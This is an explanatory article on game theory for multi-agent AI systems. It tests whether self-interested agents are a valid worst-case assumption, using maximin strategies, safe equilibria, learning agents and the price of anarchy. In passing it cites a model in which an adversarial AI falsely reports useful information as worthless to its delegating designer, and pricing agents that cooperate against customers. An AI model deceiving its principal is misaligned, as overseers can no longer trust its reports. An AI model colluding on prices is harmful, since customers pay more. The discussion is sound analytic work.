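# Self-interested agents as a worst-case assumption in multi-agent AI systems

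## What the assumption claims and how to test it

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents act in a shared environment, and what each one gets depends on what the others do. Examples include trading programs on an exchange and assistants that bargain with one another for different customers. Designers rarely know in advance how the agents will treat each other, so many assume that every agent is self-interested, meaning that it chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff, regardless of what the others get. They work out what such agents would do and treat the result as the worst that can happen. We call this practice the self-interest baseline. It is attractive because the system should only do better if real agents turn out to be kinder than assumed.

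Bad interactions between programs can be expensive. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading algorithms played a major role. They expect such interactions to become more common as AI systems control more of the world. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) borrows from economics the idea of a principal-agent problem, in which somebody acts on another's behalf while having interests of their own. An analyst can calculate, case by case, whether self-interested agents are really the worst case in such systems, and sometimes they are not.

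### The prisoner's dilemma

The calculation uses game theory. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game as a set of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The players choose at the same time. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If pᵢ is the payoff of player i, sᵢ is its strategy and s₋ᵢ is the strategies of all the others, then the combination s is a Nash equilibrium when pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ′.

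The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Suppose agents A and B each hold half of a data set and have agreed to swap. Each can send a good copy (cooperate) or junk (defect), and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting either way, and by symmetry so does B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It gives them a total of 2, while mutual cooperation would give them 6.

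### Description, simplification and worst case

Some people who assume self-interest mean it as a description of how agents behave, at least on average. Data can refute that claim. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) calls the self-interested rational actor an unrealistic picture of human interaction. He cites experiments by Fischbacher and colleagues with a public goods game, in which each person decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everybody. Only 30–40% of the participants had self-regarding preferences.

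Others use self-interest as a simplification. To predict choices, a theory must specify what the choosers are trying to maximise, and "their own payoff" is a short and workable specification. In *The Myth of Benevolence*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan write that economists know buyers and sellers meet as human beings, but model them as if they did not in order to make predictions. People can use this simplification without believing it, because its value depends on how well it predicts.

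The worst-case use differs from both. It is the claim that agents with other motives would do no more damage than self-interested ones, and it does not describe how agents actually behave. Evidence that agents are generous therefore does not refute it, but a case in which agents with some other motive do more damage would. The uses are easy to confuse. For example, a designer might learn that AI agents often cooperate and conclude that a system built for selfish agents must be safe. This mistakes evidence against self-interest as a description of agents for evidence that self-interest is the worst case.

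### Hume's knaves

Assuming self-interest as a worst case is much older than game theory. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume passed on a maxim, which he credited to political writers, that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim but private interest. Hume's knave is greedy and ambitious, but he does not set out to hurt anyone. Hume called the maxim just, though he found it strange that something should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He accepted it because a constitution that depends on the good will of the rulers gives no security. Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim from Hume's essay, as the National Constitution Center notes.

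Hume also tried to explain how a false premise could be the right one to build on, and he gave two reasons. First, an assembly decides by majority, so if private interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if no member cared about the public. Second, Hume wrote that people "will go greater lengths to serve a party" than to serve their own interest alone. Honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a party member can count on his own side to approve of whatever serves it, and he soon learns to ignore the complaints of opponents.

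That last remark is hard to reconcile with the maxim. Loyalty to a party is a disposition, a stable tendency to weigh other agents' payoffs, and it differs from self-interest because it weighs some of them positively. If loyal partisans go further than knaves, a government that can withstand knaves may still fail against partisans.

### Brennan and Buchanan's argument for cynical models

The fullest modern defence of the maxim comes from Brennan and Buchanan in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a later chapter of the same book. They argue that the self-interested individual is the right model for comparing sets of rules, above all constitutions, even if he is a "useful fiction". Part of their case is that an analyst who assumes selfish traders in markets and public-spirited officials in government cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the rules or from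 the change of assumption. The model of behaviour should therefore stay the same across institutions, though this argument does not settle which model to use.

They support this by comparing rules to contracts. Someone who pays a builder in advance will check the builder's reputation first, and would not sign with a likely cheat. Yet the lawyer drafts the contract on the assumption that the builder will cheat whenever he can, because the contract exists to cover that possibility. If the purpose of rules is likewise to turn conflicting private interests into behaviour that benefits others, then an analyst who assumes people will cooperate leaves out the problem the rules are meant to solve.

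Brennan and Buchanan claim that a person who behaves worse than average does more harm than a person who behaves equally far above average does good, so a model of average behaviour understates the expected harm. In their example, half of all monopolists maximise profit and half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. The social loss from a monopolist grows with the square of the shortfall in output. If a profit maximiser produces 10 units too few and causes a loss of 100, while a public-spirited firm causes none, the true average loss is 50. An analyst who models the average firm uses a shortfall of 5 and gets a loss of 25, half the true average.

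The argument assumes that people's interests conflict and that people value rules for the goods and services the rules help to deliver, not for their own sake. It also assumes that those goods are scarce and that demand for them falls as the price rises, which is why the loss accelerates. If these premises hold, the analyst should lean towards cynicism, but not necessarily as far as assuming that every monopolist maximises profit. On the same numbers, that assumption gives a loss of 100, twice the true loss of 50, which corresponds to a shortfall of about 7.1. Brennan and Buchanan conclude only that something reasonably close to the profit-maximising model may be justified.

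The figure of 100 works better as an upper bound, but only because the example includes nobody worse than a profit maximiser. With straight-line demand and constant unit costs, a monopolist maximises profit at half the competitive output. A monopolist who wanted customers to suffer could stop producing altogether, which would double the shortfall to 20 and quadruple the loss to 400. The bound therefore depends on the premise that self-interest lies at the bad end of the range, and nothing in the monopoly example supports that premise. Brennan and Buchanan consider malice elsewhere in the chapter. They imagine a person who spends a fifth of his income on harming a neighbour. The neighbour, who is indifferent to him, now gains twenty cents from every dollar the malicious person loses, and so has a reason to harm him in return. Brennan and Buchanan use the case to show that malice spreads, but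 leave it out of the model they recommend.

Two further arguments apply to populations with mixed motives. Brennan and Buchanan describe a prisoner's dilemma in which a mildly altruistic player values each dollar the other player receives at ten cents. With their payoffs, this player cooperates only if it expects about 90% of its partners to cooperate. Below that threshold, the altruists defect to protect themselves, and everyone behaves as if selfish. The second argument is that positions of power go to those who bid most for them, and the highest bidders are likely to be people who want to use the power for their own projects. The population average would then describe office-holders poorly.

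Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, observe that if people are in fact angels, rules made for knaves either have no effect or are wasteful. Brennan and Buchanan concede this with the example of a balanced-budget rule, which stops reckless politicians but would also stop a far-sighted one from steadying the economy. Farrant and Paganelli's stronger objection concerns Buchanan's comparison of constitutional rules to a muzzle on a tiger or a fence round a dog. They point out that a fence holds whatever the dog's character, but a rule works only if somebody writes it well and enforces it, and Buchanan's argument doesn't explain why knaves would do either. On their reading, Buchanan assumes that the people making the rules are angels, whereas Hume relied on an unwritten constitution that had grown out of centuries of knaves obstructing each other. The question of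 why knaves would write and enforce good rules also applies to whoever runs the platform on which AI agents meet.

### A number for regard

To find out whether other motives do worse than self-interest, an analyst needs some way to vary the motives while the game stays fixed. The usual device is a regard weight, written α: the weight an agent puts on each other agent's payoff next to its own. Agent i then maximises

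uᵢ = pᵢ + α × (sum of the other agents' payoffs).

At α = 0 the agent is self-interested. Above 0 it is altruistic, and at α = 1 it cares about everyone equally. Below 0 it is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to lower someone else's. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, express this as a weighted average, (1 − α) times the agent's own cost plus α times the social cost, which is equivalent when the social cost is the sum of all agents' costs. They credit what may be the first version to the economist John Ledyard. The weight α applies to what others actually receive, not to how satisfied they are once their own regard for everyone else is included.

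Machine learning researchers currently use this definition. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) train agents with a weight of 1 on themselves and α on each other agent. But they apply the weights to logarithms of payoffs, so their thresholds for cooperation differ from those for plain payoffs.

Now give both agents in the data swap the same α. Against a partner that cooperates, an agent values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 5, so it cooperates once α reaches 2/3. Against a partner that defects, it values cooperating at 5α and defecting at 1 + α, so it cooperates once α reaches 1/4. Between these thresholds each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Leaving out randomised strategies, the equilibria are:

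| Regard weight of both agents | Equilibrium play | Payoffs | Total | Lowest single payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, one defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |

At exactly 2/3, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium alongside the lopsided outcomes, and above 2/3 it is the only one. A formula from Apt and Schäfer gives the same threshold. They divide what a defector gains by leaving the best joint outcome (5 − 3 = 2) by what the group loses (6 − 5 = 1), which gives 2. Their weight applies to the total payoff, including the agent's own, so a value of x on their scale corresponds to x/(1 + x) on the scale used here, and 2 becomes 2/3.

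In this game, the self-interested baseline is a lower bound on the total but not on what each agent receives. In the middle row, where the agents are fairly considerate (α = 0.5), the total rises from 2 to 5, but one agent gets 0, whereas two self-interested agents would get 1 each. The agent that gets 0 still prefers this outcome, which it values at 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, to mutual defection, which it values at 1.5. But if it acts for a customer, the customer gets 0. The same split can occur when only one agent is considerate. If an agent at α = 0.5 is paired with a self-interested one, the self-interested agent gets 5 and its partner gets 0 in the only equilibrium.

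### The test

The statement "self-interest is the worst case" is therefore neither true nor false until the analyst specifies four things. The first is the protected party, meaning whoever the guarantee is for, which could be a single agent, the agents as a group, or people outside the game. The second is the outcome measure, such as a payoff, a total or a price. The third is the dispositions admitted, meaning the motives the agents might plausibly have. The fourth is the solution concept, a rule such as Nash equilibrium that determines which outcomes count as possible given those motives.

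With these fixed, the baseline is a bound only if no admitted mix of dispositions gives the protected party a worse outcome. Let W(α₁, …, αₙ) be the lowest value of the outcome measure across all solutions when the agents have regard weights α₁ to αₙ. The baseline is valid if W(α₁, …, αₙ) ≥ W(0, …, 0) for every admitted combination of weights. For costs, W is the highest value and the inequality reverses. The same comparison applies to motives that no single weight can express, such as loyalty to one partner and indifference to the rest.

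Whether self-interest is the worst case can depend on whom the assumption is meant to protect. Suppose the payoffs in the table are the profits of two firms whose pricing agents either keep prices high together (cooperate) or undercut each other (defect). Self-interested undercutting is the best of the four outcomes for customers, so a baseline that assumes it would treat their best case as their worst. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people do not want AI agents to cooperate in price competition, and that some approaches to AI safety also depend on competition between systems.

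They also give an example in which outsiders fare as badly as they can. Two agents jointly provide a service, each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower level, which they split equally if they tie. At 7 and 7 both get 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then has a reason to go lower still, and this continues down to 0 and 0, the only equilibrium. This happens even though both agents' payoffs always stay within 4 of the quality that the public cares about. The baseline is a valid bound for the public, but trivially so, because quality cannot fall below 0.

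The outcome measure needs the same care. Chen and colleagues judge outcomes by the original costs, not the costs altruists perceive, because how agents feel about a result does not change how well the system performs. The choice between a sum and a measure of the worst-off also matters. Xu and colleagues object that a sum can approve of extreme sacrifice by one party, as when a healthy person must give a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. The payoffs of 0 and 5 at α = 0.5 are a small example, since the total improves but one agent is worse off.

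The list of dispositions should be explicit, and it need not centre on self-interest. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who delegates to an AI without knowing whether it is aligned or adversarial. An adversarial AI in that model can report that useful information is worthless. In the data swap, the list happens to make no difference to the total, because 2 is the lowest total in the table and no motive could push the agents below it. But Chen and colleagues prove that in some other classes of games, altruism worsens the worst-case guarantee on the total.

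The result can also depend on the solution concept and on whether the game is repeated. At α = 0.5 the data swap has another equilibrium, in randomised strategies, where each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 2.56. An analyst who considered only that equilibrium would miss the zero payoff. If the same two self-interested agents meet repeatedly and value the next round at least half as much as the present one, it is an equilibrium for each to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so self-interest alone no longer determines the outcome, and the baseline has to be the worst equilibrium.

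### Maximin and worst equilibrium

"Worst case" can refer to two different calculations. The maximin value is the highest expected payoff an agent can secure whatever the others do, even if they act against their own interests. The worst equilibrium is the worst outcome among those in which every agent plays a best response in its own interest. The price of anarchy uses the second calculation, comparing the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest total cost possible.

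In the data swap, the two calculations agree. An agent that defects is sure of at least 1, which is also its equilibrium payoff. (The altruist that ended up with 0 gave up this guarantee by cooperating.) Now add a third action, sabotage, in which an agent defects and also gives up 1 of its own payoff to destroy 10 of the other's. No self-interested agent would choose sabotage, since plain defection always gives it 1 more. The only equilibrium of the single encounter is still mutual defection, with 1 for each. But the maximin value drops to −9, which is what a defector gets if its partner sabotages it.

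Whether a self-interested agent gets 1 or −9 depends on the other agent's motives. If the other agent's regard weight is below −0.1, it prefers sabotage to plain defection because it values the harm it does more than the payoff it gives up. The self-interested agent then gets −9, and the total falls from 2 to −9. The baseline therefore fails for both the single agent and the group once the analyst allows even slight spite. The maximin value still holds because it doesn't depend on the other agents' motives, but it guarantees far less.

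Repeating the game can narrow the gap even without spite. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that in infinitely repeated games, almost any feasible payoffs can occur in equilibrium, as long as no player does worse than it would if all the others conspired against it. In the game with sabotage, that limit is −9. Sufficiently patient self-interested agents can therefore keep each other close to −9 in every round by threatening worse payoffs in later rounds.

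## What one agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do

An agent that doesn't want to rely on other agents' motives can work out its maximin value and play the strategy that secures it. The calculation is usually easy, but the agent may give up a lot of payoff by playing this strategy if the others turn out to be self-interested. Suppose two trading agents, Row and Column, each choose one of two exchanges without seeing the other's choice. Top and left stand for the first exchange, bottom and right for the second, and Row's payoff is listed first.

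| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 4, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Left is dominant for Column because it gives Column a higher payoff than right whatever Row does. If Row trusts Column to be self-interested, Row expects left, plays top and gets 4. The only Nash equilibrium is (top, left).

### Calculating a maximin strategy

If Row doesn't trust Column, it can compare the worst payoff from each action, which is 0 for top and 1 for bottom. Playing bottom therefore guarantees 1. Row can guarantee a higher expected payoff by randomising. If it plays top with probability x, it expects 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x against left and 2(1 − x) against right. The first expression rises with x and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 1/5. Row then expects 1.6 against either action, which is its maximin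 value.

In larger games the same reasoning becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Agent i chooses a probability xₐ for each of its actions a, and a number v, to

maximise v, subject to Σₐ xₐ pᵢ(a, b) ≥ v for every b, with Σₐ xₐ = 1 and every xₐ ≥ 0.

Here b runs over all combinations of the other agents' actions, and the program has one constraint for each. Randomised replies need no constraints of their own, because the agent's payoff against one is an average of its payoffs against unrandomised replies and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The number of constraints is manageable with one opponent, but ten opponents with ten actions each give ten billion.

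Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out two practical advantages of maximin over Nash equilibrium. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs to find a maximin strategy, while finding an equilibrium also requires knowing the opponent's. The agent also avoids having to compute a Nash equilibrium, which no known algorithm reliably does quickly in large games, even with two players. They add that an agent with several maximin strategies can safely use any of them, whereas two agents aiming for different equilibria can both end up below their maximin values.

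Sometimes an agent doesn't even know its own payoffs and can only estimate them by running a simulator. *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games with Infinite Strategy Spaces* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti, 2019) presents algorithms for this problem in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The algorithms choose which combinations of actions to simulate next. One of them stops when it has found, with a chosen level of confidence, a strategy whose guaranteed payoff is within a chosen margin of the maximin value.

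The guarantee of 1.6 is an average. In a single round against right, Row still has a one-in-five chance of getting 0. The guarantee also depends on Column not seeing the outcome of Row's randomisation. A hostile Column that could see it would play right against top and left against bottom, so the mix would yield only 0.8 on average. Row would then do better to play bottom, which guarantees 1.

### Why self-interest is the worst case in zero-sum games

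Suppose Column wants to hold Row's payoff down. If it plays left with probability 2/5, Row gets 1.6 from either top or bottom, so Row cannot do better even if it knows Column's probabilities. No other mix holds Row lower. An agent's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold it in this way, and here it equals the maximin value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values always coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games when both players may randomise. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax principle* describes the idea behind the theorem as each player's tendency to seek the largest sure payoff.

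The equality of the two values depends only on Row's payoffs, so it also holds in the exchange game, where the payoffs do not sum to zero. In a zero-sum game, Column has a reason to minimise Row's payoff. If Row's payoff is r, Column's is −r, and a Column with regard weight α maximises −r + αr = −(1 − α)r. For every α below 1 this is a positive multiple of −r, so a spiteful, self-interested or mildly altruistic Column tries to make r as small as possible. Column prefers Row to win only when α is above 1. Self-interest is therefore as bad for Row as any disposition on the scale, and the self-interest baseline is valid without any evidence about Column's motives.

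This argument requires two players and payoffs that sum to zero. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that in other games one player is not generally trying to minimise another's reward. With three players, for instance, one agent's loss may go to either of the others, and a self-interested agent cares only about its own share.

In the exchange game, Row and Column both do best when they meet on the first exchange. To hold Row to 1.6, Column would have to play right three-fifths of the time, and each time it did, it would lose 2 if Row played top or 1 if Row played bottom. A self-interested Column has no reason to do that, but the maximin calculation protects Row against it anyway.

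### What the guarantee costs

Whether Row needs the protection depends on Column's regard weight, α. If Row plays top, Column values left at 3 + 4α and right at 1, so it switches to right once α falls below −1/2. Switching lowers Column's own payoff by 2 and Row's by 4. The table shows Row's payoff from each strategy if Column anticipates it.

| Row's strategy | Self-interested Column | Column with α below −1/2 |
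|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 |
| Top with probability 1/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If Column is self-interested, Row gets 2.4 less from the maximin mix than it could have had, a loss of more than half. The mix gives Row 1.6 whether Column plays left or right, so Row gets no more from a generous Column than from a hostile one. Other maximin strategies can give the agent more than v against some of the opponent's actions, namely those whose constraints in the linear program have slack.

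Row gets 0 because it is mistaken about Column's motive. If Row knew that α was below −1/2, it would not always play top, and in the only equilibrium Column would play left with probability 2/5 and Row would get 1.6. Both payoffs are below the self-interest baseline of 4, so that baseline is not a lower bound on what Row gets. A comparison of equilibria, which assumes that agents know each other's motives, would put Row's loss from spite at 2.4, but Row would lose 4 if it assumed the wrong motive.

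### Between trust and maximin

Row could also assign a probability to Column being hostile. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes this as a general solution concept. In an ε-safe equilibrium, an opponent plays to minimise the agent's payoff with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response for itself, while the agent plays a best response to this mixture. At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 1 the agent plays a maximin strategy.

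In the exchange game, suppose Column is hostile with probability ε. A hostile Column plays right when Row plays top, so top gives Row an expected payoff of 4(1 − ε), or 3.6 at ε = 0.1. Against the same play by Column, bottom would give Row (1 − ε) + 2ε = 1 + ε, so top is better as long as ε is below 3/5. If Row thinks ε is at least 3/5, it should play its maximin mix rather than bottom, because a hostile Column would answer bottom with left.

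The threshold can be far lower when a mistake does great harm. Ganzfried's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a narrow bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. The maximin strategy is to always swerve, and a driver should adopt it once ε reaches 0.1.

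Ganzfried's other example is a security game in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender's Nash strategy belongs to a safe equilibrium up to ε = 0.314, and its maximin strategy does so from ε = 0.569. In between, the defender uses a third mix. The defender expects about −0.96 in all three cases. The maximin mix guarantees that figure against any attacker, while the Nash mix can yield as little as −3.06 and the intermediate mix −1.77. A defender who cares about its worst case therefore has no reason to choose anything but maximin in this game. Safe equilibrium is useful in games like the exchange game, where trusting a self-interested opponent yields a payoff well above the guaranteed minimum.

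An opponent can count as irrational in Ganzfried's sense because it estimates the payoffs differently or is playing its part in a different equilibrium. This makes ε hard to estimate. The definition is also cautious, because it treats all such behaviour as if the opponent had chosen it to do the most damage. The computation is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took about 4 seconds on average for two players with 25 actions each, but almost 8 minutes for three players with 5 actions each.

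Row could instead assume that Column has one of several known payoff functions. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies this assumption in a repeated game. A learner in Row's position commits to a learning algorithm, and the opponent, which knows the algorithm, responds with whatever sequence of actions is best for itself. One of the paper's methods approaches the highest payoff the learner can secure against the worst opponent on the list. The list can include a spiteful opponent, since a payoff function can reward harm to the learner.

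One round of the exchange game shows why the list matters. Suppose Row publicly commits to playing top and bottom with equal probability. Column then values left above right by 1.5(1 + α), so every Column with a regard weight above −1 plays left, and Row gets 2.5, which is 0.9 more than the maximin value. But Row has to assume that Column doesn't care more about Row's losses than about its own gains, and Row gets 1 if that assumption is wrong.

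### Learning agents with a floor

Machine learning researchers built the maximin calculation into learning agents in the 1990s. Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994), designed for two-player zero-sum games, extended Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. Minimax-Q learns a value for each pair of actions, its own and its opponent's, and solves the linear program in each situation to decide how to play. Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning (2001) handled other games by labelling each of the other agents a friend or a foe. The learner assumes that a friend will help it reach its highest payoff and that a foe will try to minimise that payoff. In the exchange game, Row plays top if it labels Column a friend and plays the 1/5 mix if it labels Column a foe. Neither label describes a self-interested agent, though "friend" happens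 to produce the right play against one in this game.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complained that much of this research was unclear about which problem it was trying to solve. Two of them then proposed an explicit standard. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two agents that know the payoffs and play the same game many times. They ask for three guarantees on a learning agent's average payoff:

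- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a chosen class, the agent gets nearly as much as the best response to that opponent would earn.
- Safety: against any opponent at all, it gets nearly its maximin value.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it gets nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players.

The agent must meet all three guarantees with high probability, and within a number of rounds that does not grow too fast as the margins shrink. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, shows why the third guarantee is worth having. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas many learning rules of the time aimed only for the single-round equilibrium, in which both agents defect.

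Powers and Shoham's algorithm targets stationary opponents, which draw their action from the same distribution every round. It begins by "bullying", which means playing the mix of actions that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent responded in its own interest. If the opponent turns out to be stationary, the algorithm switches to a best response. Otherwise it keeps bullying if that has worked, and responds to the opponent's recent behaviour if it hasn't. Whenever its average payoff falls too far below the maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy for a while.

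With enough rounds, an agent of this kind can try for 4 and still average close to 1.6 if the attempt fails. Suppose Row plays top for 100 rounds, a hostile Column gives it 0 every time, and Row plays its maximin mix for the next 9,900. Its average is 1.584, just below the floor of 1.6. Against a self-interested Column, it would have earned 4 in every round. But the floor applies only to the average, so Row can still go through long runs of low payoffs. If Column plays left for 1,000 rounds and then right for good, a rule based only on the long-run average lets Row play top for another 1,500 rounds, at 0 each, before the average drops to 1.6. A floor on the average also gives little protection if a single round can ruin the agent.

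Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm in a tournament over a wide range of games, with 200,000 rounds per match. In the last 20,000 rounds, it earned more on average than the other algorithms against every opponent except itself. It did less well against itself because it always gave in to a persistent bully, which in games such as Chicken means accepting the worse outcome.

Later work widened the class of opponents. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* covers opponents with bounded memory, which Powers and colleagues had also addressed in 2007 with an algorithm called PCM(A). In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the agents know the payoffs. Their algorithm is designed to get the maximin value against arbitrary opponents and, against a copy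 of itself, the outcome that maximises the smaller of the two agents' gains over their maximin values. In one of their examples, both agents have a maximin value of 0.3 and get the same amount in the single-round equilibrium, but by alternating between two lopsided outcomes they can average a little over 0.92 each. Maximising the sum of their payoffs in this game would leave one agent with 0.1, less than it could have secured alone. In self-play, the algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a thousandfold. They prove that no algorithm can do much better.

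An agent with a guarantee against every possible opponent can still be exploited by one that is merely self-interested. Many learning algorithms guarantee low regret, meaning that over time they do about as well as the best single action would have done against the opponent's actual moves. But those moves depend on how the agent plays. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a result about repeated auctions in which a seller who knows that a bidder uses certain low-regret algorithms can extract everything the bidder stood to gain, even though the bidder's guarantee still holds. Powers and Shoham point out that the strongest form of the low-regret guarantee requires an agent to defect every round against tit-for-tat, although cooperating would earn it a higher reward.

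### Maximin against equilibrium outside zero-sum games

The usual objection to maximin play outside zero-sum games is that it discards information. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, describes a maximin player as treating every game as if it were zero-sum, and therefore ignoring what the opponent wants. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler also questioned the maximin principle, in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), but their doubts were about zero-sum games that unfold over several moves. For one kind of game outside the zero-sum class, they leaned towards maximin.

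Ismail gives a game equivalent to theirs:

| | Beta plays a | Beta plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Alfa plays a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Alfa plays b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Alfa plays a with probability 3/4 and Beta plays each action with probability 1/2. Their expected payoffs are 3 and 4, which are also their maximin values. But Alfa's equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee it 3, because it gets only 2 if Beta plays b. Its maximin strategy, an even mix, yields an expected 3 whatever Beta does. Ismail writes that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend here but thought maximin seemed preferable. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote Aumann's firmer view from 1985 that in such games "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

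If both agents play maximin, each has a reason to switch. If Alfa expects Beta to play its maximin strategy (a with probability 1/4), Alfa can get 4 instead of 3 by playing b. If Beta expects Alfa's even mix, it can get 7 instead of 4 by playing a. Maximin is therefore hard to defend as a prediction of what two well-informed self-interested agents will do. It is much easier to defend as advice to an agent that isn't sure what the other will do, since switching to b could leave Alfa with only 1.

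Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that two maximin players can earn more than they would in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose each agent in the data swap from the previous section has a third action that always leaves it with −1. Its partner gets −9 if it defected and 0 if it cooperated. No self-interested agent would use this action, so the only equilibrium is still mutual defection, with 1 each. But the worst payoff from defecting is now −9, while the worst from cooperating is 0, so cooperating is the maximin strategy, and two maximin agents get 3 each. Against an equilibrium player, a maximin agent would get 0 here and the other would get 5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give other games in which a maximin player does no worse than the equilibrium player it meets, so a population of maximin players could resist newcomers who play equilibrium strategies. They also prove that cases in which mutual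 maximin beats every equilibrium survive small changes in the payoffs, provided both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three.

### When the floor is too low to be useful

Ismail shows that adding a single action to a game can make the maximin value useless. The example adds an action called "trick" to the game between Alfa and Beta. A player who chooses trick gets 0. The other player also gets 0 if it chose trick, and slightly less than 0 otherwise. The outcome with payoffs of 3 and 4 remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching to trick. But the maximin values fall from 3 and 4 to 0, and the maximin strategy is now to play trick. If an agent would also get 0 by staying out of the game, the maximin value does not help it decide whether to take part.

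His remedy, maximin equilibrium, evaluates each combination of strategies by the worst outcome that could result if the opponent either sticks to it or switches to a strategy with a higher payoff for the opponent. Switching to trick doesn't raise the opponent's payoff, so the calculation ignores it. In the exchange game, this method gives Row 4 from top and left, because no switch would benefit Column. It reaches the higher figure by assuming that Column isn't spiteful, so it doesn't show how Row would fare if Column were.

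An analyst can keep the ordinary maximin value and ask how hostile an opponent would have to be to push the agent down to it. One measure is the ratio of what the opponent gives up to what the agent loses as a result. For Column playing right against top, the ratio is 2/4, so a regard weight below −0.5 is enough. Sabotage in the previous section lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 compared with plain defection and its partner's by 10, so the ratio is only 0.1. If Alfa plays its even mix in Ismail's game, Beta could earn 7 by playing a. By choosing trick, Beta would give up that 7 to lower Alfa's payoff by about 3, a ratio of about 2.3. The floor of −9 that sabotage creates deserves to be taken seriously, because even slight spite could bring it about. The floor of 0 in Ismail's game requires an opponent that values Alfa's losses more than twice as highly as its own gains.

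The ratio is only a guide to deliberate harm. An agent with a bug or a wrong estimate of the payoffs might play trick without hostility, and a patient self-interested agent might play it to carry out a threat. How much these possibilities should lower the guarantee depends on how often they occur and whether the harmed agent could absorb the loss.

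## How bad the total can get when every agent is self-interested

The maximin value is a guarantee for a single agent. A designer who wants to protect the agents as a group needs to know how high their total cost could go if each looked after itself. The price of anarchy measures this by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest total possible, so a ratio of 1 means that self-interest adds nothing to the total. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 (Bilò, 2013, *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*).

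An upper bound on the ratio covers every equilibrium, so the designer doesn't have to predict which one the agents will reach. The most useful bounds hold for a whole class of games, because designers rarely know the exact game in advance. No bound holds for all games because, as Bilò notes, the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma can be arbitrarily worse than cooperation. The best-known results concern congestion, where a resource becomes slower or more expensive as more agents use it.

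### Pigou's two roads

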